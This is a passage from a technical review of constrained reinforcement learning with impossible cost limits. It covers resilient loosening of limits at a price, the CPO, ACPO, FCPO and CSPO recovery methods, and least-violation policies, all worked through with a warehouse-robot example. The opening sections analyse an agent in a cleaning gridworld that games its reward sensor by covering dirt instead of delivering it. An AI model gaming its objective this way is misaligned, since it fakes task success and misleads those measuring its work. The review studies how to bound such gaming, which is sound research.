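Each unit of loosening therefore weakens the guarantee by one delivery. If the sensor's score rises by 4, a cap of 0 guarantees four deliveries, a cap of 1 guarantees three, and a cap of 4 guarantees none. The bound uses the rise in the score, not the final score of 23, most of which comes from the 20 cells that were clean at the start. A limit on the average number of gaming events gives the same bound only on average. If that limit is one per episode, the agent could cover all four patches in a quarter of its episodes and actually clean them in the rest.

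The identity also shows what capping the multiplier would do here. Subtracting λ times the cost gives

proxy total − λ × cost total = true total + (1 − λ) × cost total.

At λ = 1, the agent is in effect maximising the true score. Below 1, each gaming event still adds to its objective, so covering would still be worthwhile with a cap of 0.9. This calculation ignores discounting, which weakens the penalty for undelivered dirt. Osei uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps after a pick-up counts for slightly less than the 1 point the pick-up earned.

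Some of the published figures are inconsistent. With 20 clean cells at the start, a final score of 23 means a rise of 3, but the paper reports a proxy total of 2 for the first agent. If that agent also picked up a patch and never delivered it, its proxy and cost totals would both be 3, and the identity would still hold. The second agent has a cost total of 1, so it must have finished while still carrying dirt, although the text says there was no abandonment.

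The experiment is small, and the paper is a single-author preprint. Both agents trained on one fixed layout, and Osei reports one final run for each. The penalty stayed at 2, so the experiment did not test an adaptive multiplier. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes rather than 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, new experience overwrote the demonstrations and the agent's true score fell back towards that of the first agent, so the penalty alone may not be enough.

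The hard cap is untested. Osei suggests enforcing it by ending the episode or blocking further covering after K gaming events. But the agent could still be carrying dirt when the episode ends, which would add one more event and weaken the guarantee by one delivery. The guarantee also requires a cost that captures every way of gaming the sensor. Osei could write such a cost because the environment has only two ways to game the sensor. A collision count or a speed penalty has no such fixed relation to the true objective.

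### Has anyone tested whether loosening leads to gaming?

No published experiment appears to have loosened a limit step by step and inspected the agents for reward gaming. Spoor and colleagues vary the limit but report only return and cost, and Tomilin and colleagues vary it to measure the trade-off between reward and safety. Return and cost alone can't reveal gaming, since a policy that games its reward can score well on both.

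*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) raised a limit from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 in two gridworlds while learning a cost function from an expert's behaviour. With higher limits, the learned function assigned high costs to more states and actions. The experiment did not examine what agents did under that function.

The existing evidence compares agents that have a constraint with agents that have none. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent is supposed to drive round a track and collects reward on marked tiles. Without constraints, it moves back and forth on one tile and earns more than an expert who drives round as intended. The first agent in Osei's gridworld also games its reward when nothing forbids the exploit. In both cases, though, the researchers designed the environment to include the exploit.

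These results make it plausible that dropping a limit can bring back gaming that the limit was preventing. They don't show how much gaming a partial loosening would permit, or how common the problem is in tasks not designed to show it. An easy first test would be to train agents in Osei's gridworld with caps from 0 to 4 and count the covered patches.

### When loosening is harmless

Loosening a limit that is too tight does not necessarily permit unwanted behaviour. For instance, raising the warehouse robot's limit from 2 to 3 only replaces idling with careful trips. Some limits can even be dropped with little effect. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with no limit on the eight *CRAX* tasks, and the agents stayed below a cost of 25 in two tasks at the easiest level, one at medium difficulty and none at the hardest level.

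Sometimes the designer can loosen only the part of a limit that is too strict. In the cleaning gridworld, an agent exceeds a cap of 0 if it games the sensor by covering a patch of dirt, but also if it works honestly and runs out of time while still carrying dirt. Raising the cap to 1 allows the honest failure but also permits one covered patch. If the designer counts the two events separately, they can allow one undelivered patch and still forbid covering.

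Keeping an impossible limit can itself encourage gaming, because training pushes the counted cost down in any way available. Suppose the warehouse robot can end a run by driving into a shelf, which earns no reward and is counted as a cost of only 0.5. The nominal limit of 1 can now be met, but the best policy under it crashes on 80 per cent of runs and drives carefully on the rest. At a limit of 3, the best policy never crashes.

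## Can the learner choose how far to loosen, at a stated price?

A designer who has to loosen a limit but doesn't know how far can put a price on loosening and let training find the new limit. Ding and colleagues call this resilient constrained reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a function h(u), the price of raising the limit by u, and the learner chooses the policy and the loosening together:

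maximise J_R(π) − h(u) over policies π and loosenings u ≥ 0, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + u.

The penalty h(u) is zero at u = 0 and convex, so each further unit of loosening adds at least as much penalty as the one before. With several limits, each has its own u, and h gives a single penalty for all of them together.

Ding and colleagues write their constraints as utilities that must stay above a threshold, rather than costs that must stay below one. They shift the threshold by ξ. A negative ξ loosens it and a positive ξ tightens it, so u here stands for −ξ. Under the prices they test, tightening is penalized and never raises the reward, so the best solution never does it. Their formal definition calls h concave, but their proofs need it to be convex.

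The idea comes from control theory. In *Resilient Control*, Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020) studied machines facing disturbances so severe that no plan satisfies every requirement. They took the word "resilient" from ecology, where it describes an ecosystem that survives a shock by changing how it works. In one simulation, a small drone must fly along a corridor into a room, and a box of unknown weight may block the way. The controller can exceed its thrust limit or stop short of the room, with a penalty for either. With a medium box, it uses extra thrust and gets almost to the target. With a heavy box, the extra thrust isn't worth the penalty, so the drone stops outside. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, extended the method to supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, and Ding and colleagues extended it to CMDPs.

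### Where loosening stops

Let V(d) be the best reward the learner can get under cost limit d, which is the height of the reward–cost frontier at d. The learner chooses the loosening u to maximise V(d + u) − h(u), where h(u) is the price of loosening by u. V is concave and h is convex, so any local maximum of this difference is also a global maximum.

At the best u, a little more loosening can't gain more reward than it costs, and a little less must lose at least as much reward as it saves. For a small ε, that means

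V(d + u + ε) − V(d + u) ≤ h(u + ε) − h(u), and

V(d + u) − V(d + u − ε) ≥ h(u) − h(u − ε).

Dividing by ε and letting it shrink leaves the marginal price h′(u) between two slopes. It is at least the frontier's slope just above the new limit and at most the slope just below it. Where the frontier has no corner, the two slopes are equal and

V′(d + u) = h′(u).

Loosening therefore stops where its marginal price equals the marginal reward it adds, a point Ding and colleagues call the resilient equilibrium. The slope of the frontier is also the optimal multiplier, so at the equilibrium the multiplier equals the marginal price. If the new limit is the minimum achievable cost, the slope below it counts as infinite, because no policy could meet a tighter limit. At u = 0 only the first inequality applies.

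As u grows, the frontier flattens while the marginal price stays the same or rises, so an equilibrium always exists. If h is strictly convex, there is only one.

### The warehouse robot at four prices

Suppose the robot's designer keeps the nominal limit of 1 and sets h(u) = αu², so the marginal price is 2αu. Every policy costs at least 2, so u must be at least 1.

| α | Loosening u | New limit | Marginal price there | Policy | Reward | Total price |
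|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | idle | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | careful | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | half careful, half direct | 7 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 9 | 0.8 | direct | 10 | 3.2 |

Each unit of loosening adds 4 to the reward between limits of 2 and 3, and 1 between limits of 3 and 9. At α = 3, the marginal price is already 6 at the first feasible limit, so the robot idles. At α = 0.5, the marginal price is between 1 and 4 when the limit reaches 3, so loosening stops there. At α = 0.1, loosening continues until u = 5, where the marginal price reaches 1. At α = 0.05, the marginal price is still below 1 when the frontier goes flat at a limit of 9, so loosening continues to that limit.

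Any price α from 0.25 to 1 gives a limit of 3, so a designer with only a rough idea of the price would still get the same behaviour. Below 0.25 the limit is much more sensitive to the price, rising from 3.5 at α = 0.2 to 6 at α = 0.1.

A linear price, h(u) = cu, has the same marginal price everywhere and gives the same behaviour as capping the multiplier at c. Hounie and colleagues make the equivalent point that, as long as the limit is exceeded, a linear price turns the problem back into ordinary training with a fixed penalty. Chamon and colleagues say that a linear price c leads to a loosening of 1/c regardless of the disturbance. This appears to be a mistake, because a linear price fixes the multiplier, and the loosening then depends on the frontier. For the robot at c = 0.5, their formula gives a loosening of 2, but the best loosening is 8.

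### Three updates per step

The basic algorithm, ResPG-PD (resilient policy gradient primal–dual), starts with a uniformly random policy, no loosening and a multiplier of zero. Each step updates all three at once from their current values.

Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected total of reward minus λ_t times cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. To update the policy in each state, the algorithm adds ηQ_t(s, a) to the probability of each action and replaces the results with the nearest valid set of probabilities. This makes actions with high Q_t more likely.

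The loosening then follows the multiplier:

u_{t+1} = u_t + η(λ_t − h′(u_t)).

The algorithm raises u while the multiplier exceeds the marginal price and lowers u when the multiplier is below it. It also keeps u within the range of possible total costs.

The multiplier update is the usual dual update, measured against the loosened limit:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(J_C(π_t) − d − u_t),

with the result kept between 0 and a ceiling λ_max.

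Suppose α = 0.5, η = 0.1, and the robot always uses the best policy for its current multiplier, as in the earlier examples. After two updates the multiplier is 1.6, and the robot goes carefully from then on. The loosening is still only 0.08, so the multiplier keeps rising, to about 2.9 after 16 updates. By then the loosening is large enough to stop the rise, and the multiplier and the loosening both settle at 2. Under the ordinary dual update, the multiplier was 12.6 after 100 updates and still rising.

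When the price is quadratic, one can skip the separate update for u. The best loosening for a given multiplier is λ/(2α), and Chamon and colleagues substitute the equivalent formula straight into their multiplier update. It then reads

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d − λ/(2α))).

The last term stops the multiplier from growing forever. It has the same effect as the small penalty on the multiplier that Lu and colleagues add to make the final policy converge. A penalty of strength μ is equivalent to letting the learner loosen the limit by u at a price of u²/(2μ), so an engineer who adds the penalty for stability also sets that price.

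### What the guarantees cover

Most convergence proofs assume a policy strictly inside the nominal limit, and the robot has none. Ding and colleagues assume only that some policy π and loosening u together satisfy J_C(π) < d + u by some margin. Because the learner chooses u as well as the policy, such a pair is strictly feasible in the enlarged problem, and the usual proof of strong duality applies. For the robot, going carefully with u = 3 is such a pair, since the cost is 3 and the loosened limit is 4. Because u can be large, practically every CMDP has such a pair.

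The pair also gives an upper bound on the multiplier, derived in the same way as the earlier bound under Slater's condition. The optimal multiplier is at most the gap between the best achievable value of J_R − h(u) and the pair's value, divided by the pair's margin. At α = 0.5, the best value is 4 − 2 = 2, the pair's value is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and its margin is 1, so the multiplier is at most 2.5. Its true value is 2. ResPG-PD sets λ_max to twice such a bound, which is high enough that the cap doesn't loosen the limit any further.

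If the step size is 1/√T, the average shortfall from the best J_R − h(u) over T updates shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, and so does the average excess of cost over the loosened limit. The rate doesn't depend on the number of states, but the constants can be large. With one limit, a discount factor of 0.9 and h(u) = 0.2u², the bound in the proof guarantees an average shortfall below 1 only after about 650,000 updates, in a problem whose total reward is at most 10.

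The excess in this theorem is measured from the loosened limit, so at α = 0.05 the robot's excess is zero even though its cost is nine times the nominal limit.

An average guarantee also allows the policy to keep oscillating. At α = 0.1 the robot needs a multiplier of exactly 1, where the careful and direct policies tie, so it can oscillate between them as it did under an ordinary limit of 6. The second algorithm, ResOPG-PD, damps these oscillations with an "optimistic" step. It keeps two copies each of the policy, the loosening and the multiplier. It updates one set using the latest gradients as a forecast, recomputes the gradients there, and uses those to update the other set.

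With this change, the final policy itself converges. Its squared distance from the set of solutions shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and getting within ε of the best value takes on the order of 1/ε² updates. The proof requires a strongly convex price, such as αu², so it doesn't cover a linear one. It also requires that runs can start in any state and that all optimal policies visit each state equally often. Both algorithms use exact values for reward and cost, not estimates from sampled episodes.

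### Three small experiments

Ding and colleagues tested both algorithms on three problems with a discount factor of 0.9 and quadratic prices for loosening. In all three, the constraints set minimum values for a utility, and no policy can meet the initial minimums.

The first is a randomly generated CMDP with 20 states and five actions. The agent had to collect a utility of at least 8, but no policy could collect more than 5.56. The researchers computed the exact solutions separately and tried α = 0.03, 0.2 and 1. ResOPG-PD converged to the solution for all three values of α. ResPG-PD converged for 0.2 and 1 but oscillated for 0.03. Higher values of α led to less loosening, as they should.

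In the second, an agent moves between three locations. Each step at S0 earns a reward of 1. Each step at S1 counts 1 towards a floor of 7, and each step at S2 counts 1.2 towards a floor of 9. With discounting, a run amounts to 10 steps. Meeting the S1 floor takes 7 of them and meeting the S2 floor takes 7.5, so the agent can meet either floor but not both.

With a penalty of 0.1u² for lowering a floor by u, both algorithms lowered the S1 floor more than the S2 floor. The problem is small enough to solve by hand. Lowering the S1 floor by 1 frees one step for S0, so loosening stops when the marginal penalty, 0.2u, reaches 1, at u = 5. Lowering the S2 floor by 1 frees only 1/1.2 of a step, so loosening stops at about u = 4.2. The S1 floor falls from 7 to 2 and the S2 floor from 9 to about 4.8, and the agent spends about 4 of its 10 steps at S0.

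Much less loosening would make the two floors compatible. The smallest sufficient loosening, measured by the sum of squares, is about 2.9 for S1 and 2.4 for S2. The remaining 43 per cent or so of each loosening the learner chose only increases reward. This price would be far too low for a designer who wanted only a feasible problem.

The third problem is the same task on a 10 × 10 grid, with the same floors and a price of 0.08u². For comparison, Ding and colleagues ran ResOPG-PD with the loosening fixed at zero, and the resulting policy never monitored the rewarded area. With loosening, the policy divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward.

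That comparison confirms that letting the learner choose how far to loosen the limit avoids the collapse of ordinary Lagrangian training. But many other changes would avoid it too, including raising the limit by hand or using a fixed penalty, and the experiments test neither. The experiments also don't cover noisy cost estimates or neural networks, which Ding and colleagues leave to future work.

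### Versions with neural networks

Loosening limits at a stated price already works with neural networks in supervised learning. Hounie and colleagues trained image classifiers whose loss had to stay low when the images were rotated, shifted or rescaled, without knowing which of these requirements suited the data. On handwritten digits shifted at random, accuracy was 93.7 per cent with fixed limits, 94.6 per cent with no limits and 95.2 per cent with limits loosened at a price. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses the same equilibrium to adjust target losses that may be too strict for any forecasting model to meet.

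Two papers continue this supervised line of work. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) requires each layer of a network to reduce the previous layer's loss by a set fraction, and adds a quadratic penalty for missing that target. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) trains a second network to choose the slack for constraints that must hold over a continuous range of inputs. Neither paper involves sequential decisions, where each action affects the next state.

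Slides from Duke University (2024) come closer to reinforcement learning. They describe neural-network policies for managing radio resources, trained together with multipliers under adjustable requirements. They also give a bound on the error from using a neural network that is proportional to the sum of the multipliers, so a very large multiplier would make the bound useless. Under an impossible hard limit the multiplier grows forever, whereas a suitable price on loosening keeps it finite. Pricing may therefore be more useful with neural networks than in the small problems of Ding and colleagues.

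*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) also varies the cost limit during training, but does so to help the agent find better policies. It compares methods at the same final limit, so it doesn't need a rule for how much extra cost is acceptable.

### The price is a specification too

Pricing still requires the designer to choose a number they may get wrong, but a price describes what they are willing to give up, while a workable limit also depends on what the environment allows. The warehouse designer can't know in advance that every policy costs at least 2. But they may be able to say that when the robot is 2 over the limit, one more unit of cost would have to earn at least 2 in reward. For h(u) = αu², the derivative at u = 2 is 4α, and setting it equal to 2 gives α = 0.5.

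With a price function, unlike with MetaL, the designer writes down the exchange rate between reward and cost before training, so others can dispute it. The loosening is also an explicit number that the designer can report.

Letting the learner choose how far to loosen doesn't help if the price is set carelessly. At α = 0.05, the robot takes the direct route on every run, as it would with no limit. Lowering α until the reward looks acceptable is no better than raising the limit until it does, and it carries the same risk of rewarding a gamed score.

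Under a quadratic price, the final limit still depends on the nominal limit. At α = 0.1, the robot's final limit is the nominal limit plus 5, so any error in guessing the nominal limit shifts the final limit by the same amount. For example, starting from 0 instead of 1 would give a final limit of 5 instead of 6.

When there are several limits, the prices determine how far each one is loosened. In the version of the warehouse with limits of 1.5 on blocked aisles and 1 on near misses, going carefully breaks only the aisle limit, by 0.5. But if the price of loosening each limit by u is 0.5u², the best policy goes direct on 13 per cent of runs, which raises near misses from 1 to 1.91. Using the same price for both limits means counting a near miss with a person as no worse than a blocked aisle. Multiplying the price for the near-miss limit by ten brings near misses down to about 1.09, still slightly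 above the original limit.

Hounie and colleagues trained one image classifier on data held by many clients. To protect each client, they required that no client's loss be much above the average. Loosening at a stated price relaxed this requirement most for clients with many examples from the less common classes, because meeting it for them reduced average performance most. The researchers ranked clients by accuracy with and without loosening, then compared equal ranks. Accuracy improved at between 77 and 94 per cent of ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points, while the largest loss at any rank was 23.3 points.

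They intended this result, since the method is supposed to sacrifice outliers to benefit the majority. But if the limit exists to protect the outliers, the difficulty of meeting it is a poor reason to loosen it. Chamon and colleagues advise keeping critical requirements hard and allowing only the rest to be loosened, at a stated penalty. They formulate a problem that combines both kinds of requirement but leave solving it to later work because it isn't convex.

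### Loosening limits that a policy could meet

With a quadratic price, the learner also loosens limits that it could meet. The marginal price is zero at u = 0, so a small loosening adds almost nothing to the price, and the learner loosens the limit whenever the frontier is still rising. At α = 0.5, the robot's limit moves from 5 to 6 even though many policies meet a limit of 5. Chamon and colleagues saw this in their drone, which exceeded its thrust limit at the start of the flight to get going faster. They call such violations "unnecessary yet beneficial", and add that the violations make no sense if the hardware sets the thrust limit.

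A designer can prevent most of this by setting a marginal price that starts above zero. With h(u) = u + 0.5u², it starts at 1, which equals the reward gained per unit of loosening above a limit of 3. A nominal limit of 5 then stays at 5, while a nominal limit of 1 still moves to 3, where the robot goes carefully. Choosing the starting price requires some idea of the frontier's slope, though, because a starting price of 4 or more would leave the robot idling at a limit of 2.

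### Adding a ceiling

The method does not prevent the total loosening from becoming very large, because Ding and colleagues bound u only by the largest possible total cost. A designer who knows that a cost above 4 is unacceptable should therefore add the ceiling u ≤ 3 to the robot's problem. At α = 0.05, the limit then rises only to 4 instead of 9, and the reward is 5 instead of 10. If the ceiling is too low to allow any feasible policy (below 1 in this case), the original failure returns and the multiplier climbs again.

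In Osei's cleaning gridworld, a cap on gaming events guarantees a minimum true score, but a price alone does not. At a price of 0.1u², the marginal price is only 0.8 even after four covered patches. Each covered patch adds one point to the sensor's score, so the agent would gain by covering every patch it couldn't deliver. A ceiling on the loosened limit restores the guarantee, but only on average.

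The price, like the ordinary dual update, depends only on average cost, so it doesn't discourage a policy that concentrates its harm in a few runs. The original control version is stricter here because Chamon and colleagues give each possible disturbance its own loosening and price, weighted by how likely the disturbance is.

### Paying for a failed training run

The equilibrium requires the learner to find the best policy for each multiplier, which it may not do in deep reinforcement learning. Because the amount of loosening depends on the multiplier, poor training can loosen a limit that a better learner would have met.

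In Shmueli and Shperberg's faulty simulator, for example, the policy always picks the unsafe action, which has a real cost of 1. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and loosening it by u has a price of 3u². With accurate costs, the loosening would stop at about 0.17. With the faulty simulator, the multiplier does not change the policy, so the loosening rises to 0.5, where the limit equals the policy's real cost, and the multiplier settles at 3.

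An ordinary multiplier would keep climbing, so an engineer could at least see that something was wrong. When the learner can loosen the limit at a price, that sign is missing, because training appears to converge and the policy meets its new limit. A higher price would change only the value at which the multiplier settles, not the policy or the final limit. An engineer could detect the error by training a second policy on measured costs at the original limit.

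## Which methods put returning to the limits before reward?

A penalty for loosening the limit lets the agent trade violations for reward. Some methods instead lower the cost whenever a policy exceeds its limit, and increase reward only once the policy is back within the limit. Researchers designed most of these methods for policies that exceed a feasible limit. When no policy can meet the limit, the methods differ in what they do.

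### The recovery step in CPO

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), from 2017, is the model for several later versions. It changes the policy in small steps, each confined to a trust region, which is the set of policies whose action probabilities differ only slightly from the current ones. Let v be the current violation J_C − d, let g and b be the gradients of reward and cost with respect to the policy's parameters, and let H be a matrix that measures how much a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. CPO looks for the parameter change x that solves

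maximise gᵀx subject to v + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where δ sets the size of the trust region. The first inequality is the cost limit, with a straight-line approximation in place of the true cost.

One step can lower the approximate cost by at most √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b). If v is larger than that, no step satisfies both inequalities. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost fastest:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b.

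A single recovery step shows only that no nearby policy meets the limit. Suppose the warehouse robot starts by choosing each of its three actions equally often, at an average cost of 4.67. In a one-step problem like this, one update can lower the average cost by at most √(2δ) times the standard deviation of the cost, which is about 0.44 when δ is 0.01, the value in the paper's experiments. At a limit of 4.5, the robot can comply in one ordinary update. At a limit of 4, it needs a recovery step first, although many policies meet that limit. At the nominal limit of 1, every policy exceeds the limit by at least 1 and no update can lower the cost by more than 0.5, so every update is a recovery step and the robot drifts towards idling.

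CPO computes its multipliers afresh at every update, so it doesn't suffer from windup. If the designer raises the limit from 1 to 5, the very next update pursues reward again. (A network that has become almost certain to idle may still learn slowly, because it rarely tries anything else.)

The paper also bounds the overshoot from an ordinary update. The new cost exceeds the limit by at most √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest average change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing the next action with the new policy instead of the old one. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, the bound is about 5,600ε, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee. The bound also assumes that the ordinary update has a solution, so it doesn't cover recovery steps.

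The experiments are more encouraging, because CPO approximately met every limit. A point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, and the first two also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The limits ranged from 0.1 bombs per episode to a cost of 10 for leaving the zone. A Lagrangian learner with the same trust region usually met the limits by the end of training, but not throughout it. In one task it stayed roughly within the limit until the four-legged robot learned to run, and then the cost jumped before the multiplier had adjusted. Since CPO could meet every limit, these experiments don't show how it behaves when a limit is impossible to meet.

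*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) takes a reward step first and then projects the result back onto the constraint set. This keeps each update solvable without a separate recovery step. But the linear approximation of the constraint can contain a point that meets the limit even when no real policy does. For a violation v, the distance to that point grows as v/√(bᵀH⁻¹b). It becomes very large near the minimum achievable cost, where the cost gradient b shrinks towards zero. Projection can also reduce reward when the limit can be met. In a later comparison in *CSPO*, the projection method reached a reward of 1,729 with a four-legged robot and CPO reached 3,056, both within a cost limit of 25.

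### ACPO also lowers reward

*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2023) adapts CPO to limits on the average cost per step over an indefinitely long run. In the doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), whose first chapter is the ACPO paper, Agnihotri argues that average cost suits systems that run continuously or for long periods. CPO's bound on overshoot is no use here because it becomes infinite as γ approaches 1. ACPO replaces it with a bound that depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

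Its recovery step mixes two directions:

x = −√(2δ) [t H⁻¹b / √(bᵀH⁻¹b) + (1 − t) H⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g)].

When t = 1, this is CPO's recovery step. Agnihotri and colleagues say they added the second term to keep the recovered policy's reward close to the old policy's. But the minus sign applies to both terms, so the second term lowers reward. They acknowledge this later in the paper and argue that, in their environments, lowering reward is bound to lower the violation too.

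That argument fails where the rewarding action is also the safe one. To first order, ACPO's step lowers cost by t + (1 − t)κ times as much as CPO's, where κ, from −1 to 1, measures how closely the reward and cost gradients align. In the two-cost version of the warehouse, the direct route earns the most and blocks the aisles least. If the robot starts with equal probabilities and has to reduce blocked aisles, κ is about −0.92. At t = 0.75 the step reduces blockages about half as much as CPO's, and below about t = 0.48 it increases them.

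ACPO's average reward was 52.5 per cent higher than CPO's in a gathering task with a point mass and 41.1 per cent higher with a four-legged robot, over five runs each. It was 36.1 and 61.5 per cent higher than the projection method's on the same tasks. The altered recovery step probably contributed little to these gains, since t = 0.75 and t = 1 performed best across all tasks, and t = 1 is CPO's own rule. ACPO violated its limits more in two larger tasks, Grid and Bottleneck.

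None of this tests an impossible limit, and ACPO as published might never change the policy under one. After each proposal, it shortens the step until the new policy meets the limit, and if no shortened step does, it leaves the policy unchanged. Taken literally, that rule rejects every step when the limit cannot be met, including steps that would lower the cost. CPO's pseudocode has a similar check. An implementation meant to recover has to accept any step that reduces the violation.

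### FCPO puts a fixed price on violations

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the unsolvable update by turning the limits into penalties. Within the trust region, their method, FCPO, looks for the policy that maximises

predicted reward − σ Σ_k max(0, v_k),

where v_k is the predicted violation of limit k. Every policy is now allowed, so there is always a solution.

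The penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, which makes it awkward to optimise directly. FCPO uses ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits a hard problem into easier ones and solves them in turn. One step improves the policy, a second updates a slack variable for each limit, and a third updates the multipliers. Solving the second step by hand and substituting the answer into the third gives

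λ_k ← min(σ, max(0, λ_k + ρv_k)),

where ρ is a step size. This is the ordinary dual update with a cap of σ. The policy step adds a quadratic penalty, which damps oscillations much as a PID controller does.

FCPO therefore puts the limit first only if σ is large enough, which for the robot at the nominal limit means above 4. Sun and colleagues prove that with a sufficiently large σ, the violation never increases from one update to the next, from any starting policy, including one outside the limits. With σ = 3, the idle robot would switch to careful and increase its violation, because the switch adds 4 to the reward and only 3 to the penalty. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the violation ever reaches zero, and it can't reach zero if the limit is impossible to meet.

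They tested FCPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, training for 10 million steps. In the final evaluation, which used one training seed and ten evaluation seeds, FCPO met the limit on six. On a swimming task it earned 147 at a cost of 19, while the best competitor within the limit earned 41. It missed the limit in the two goal-reaching tasks, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4. (The table gives CPO and another method identical figures for one car task, probably through a copying error, so that comparison is unreliable.)

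The limits missed in those two cases look achievable. CSPO later met a limit of 25 on tasks with the same names, though perhaps at a different difficulty level. When Sun and colleagues varied σ from 5 to 40, the results hardly changed on most tasks, as expected if the multipliers settled below the cap. In the point-mass goal task, though, the cost fell from 33.5 at σ = 10 to 27.3 at σ = 40, and the reward fell too. σ would matter much more if the limit were impossible to meet.

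### CSPO scales its correction

How much the policy must change to remove a violation depends on how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters. To first order, the shortest parameter change that removes a violation v has length v/‖b‖, where ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient. For a violation of 10, this is 5 if the gradient has length 2, and 20 if it has length 0.5.

*CSPO* builds this into a Lagrangian method by replacing the multiplier in the policy update with

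λ + α max(0, v) / (‖b‖² + ε),

where α is the fraction of the violation to remove and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The second term strengthens the penalty as soon as the policy breaks the limit, before λ has had time to rise, and disappears once the policy is back inside. It is weaker where the cost is steep, so that the policy doesn't overshoot.

CSPO was tested on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds each, and its average cost was within the limit on every one. On all four navigation tasks, it had the highest return of any method that met the limit. On PointGoal, for example, its return was 23.8 at a cost of 23.7. It did worse with the HalfCheetah robot, where its return was 2,008 and another method reached 2,871 within the same limit.

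The paper also measures how many training epochs a policy takes to meet the cost limits again after a violation. A simulated humanoid took 2.3 epochs where the cost was least sensitive to the policy and 6.2 where it was most sensitive. CSPO is designed to be more conservative where the cost is highly sensitive, and the humanoid kept about 99 per cent of its reward while recovering there.

CSPO's theory assumes that some policy is strictly inside the limit, so an impossible limit would undermine this design. Near the minimum achievable cost, the gradient shrinks and the correction's weight rises towards αv/ε, although the software clips it. CSPO's practical update does not cap the ordinary multiplier, which also keeps rising, so windup returns. The time to recover would be infinite, because no policy can meet the limit.

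### The least-violation policy

Recovery steps specify how to train a policy, but it isn't always clear what policy they lead to when a limit can't be met. A least-violation policy is instead defined by its outcome. It has the highest reward among the policies with the smallest achievable total violation.

In a small, known CMDP, two linear programmes can put returning to the limits before reward. The first minimises Σ_k u_k, where each u_k ≥ 0 is the amount by which limit k may be exceeded. The second maximises reward while holding that sum at its minimum. If the limits are feasible, the minimum is zero and the second programme is the original problem, so the designer can use this method from the start without giving up any reward.

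At the nominal limit of 1, the warehouse robot idles, which breaches the limit by the smallest possible amount but gets no work done. Reward only breaks ties. If the robot had a second parking place, also with a cost of 2, where it could sort parcels for a reward of 1, the least-violation policy would park there. CPO's recovery steps would not distinguish between the two places, and ACPO's, with t below 1, would lead to the one with no reward.

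The ideal Lagrangian learner reaches the same policy once its multiplier is high enough, but the multiplier then keeps rising. With a neural network, an engineer can approximate the two stages by training on cost alone, setting the limit slightly above the lowest cost found, and then training normally. This tolerance is necessary because noisy cost estimates never tie exactly. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot would go carefully on a tenth of its runs and earn 0.4. This method also raises the limit, but the size of the increase doesn't depend on how much reward it brings. If the cost-only training does poorly, the limit will be set too high.

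If limits come strictly before reward, no amount of reward can justify a larger violation. Idling would still be the least-violation policy if going carefully earned a reward of 4,000 instead of 4. That may be right when the limit is on serious injuries, but it is hard to defend for a blocked aisle.

### Several ways to add up violations

With one limit, everyone agrees which violation is smallest. With several, the designer has to decide how to compare them. The two-cost warehouse has limits of 1.5 blocked aisles and 1 near miss, which no policy can meet together. Idling blocks 2 aisles and causes no near misses, while going direct blocks 1 and causes 8. The least-violation policy depends on the rule:

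| Rule | Share of runs direct (rest idle) | Excess blocked aisles | Excess near misses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum | 1/8 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Smallest sum, aisles weighted 10 to 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Near misses ranked first | 1/8 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Blocked aisles ranked first | 1/2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Smallest worst violation | 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 1.31 |

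A ranked rule reduces the first violation as far as possible before reducing the second. A weighted sum can have the same effect. Each direct run that replaces an idle one removes one blocked aisle and adds 8 near misses, so the answer changes abruptly when the weight on aisles passes 8. A designer could pass 8 by accident by recording minutes of blockage instead of the number of blockages. If each blockage lasts ten minutes, a plain sum then weights aisles 10 to 1, and the robot causes four near misses per run on average.

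The worst-violation rule gives 1/3 here, which is the Slater margin with its sign reversed. Ordinary Lagrangian training tends towards the sum-of-squares result. If both multipliers have the same step size, they increase together along the line where idling and going direct score equally, and the robot's average violations approach the figures in the last row. By choosing the step sizes, a designer therefore also chooses a rule for comparing the two violations, even without having thought about it.

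None of these rules makes the robot go carefully, which would break only the aisle limit, by 0.5, and earn 4. The smallest sum of violations is only 0.125 lower, and reaching it means giving up 2.75 of reward and causing 8 near misses on one run in eight. FCPO's softer priority does better here. Its penalty uses the plain sum, and with σ at 5, 10 or 20 the robot would go carefully on every run. With σ at 40, the robot would switch to the mixture of idling and going direct.

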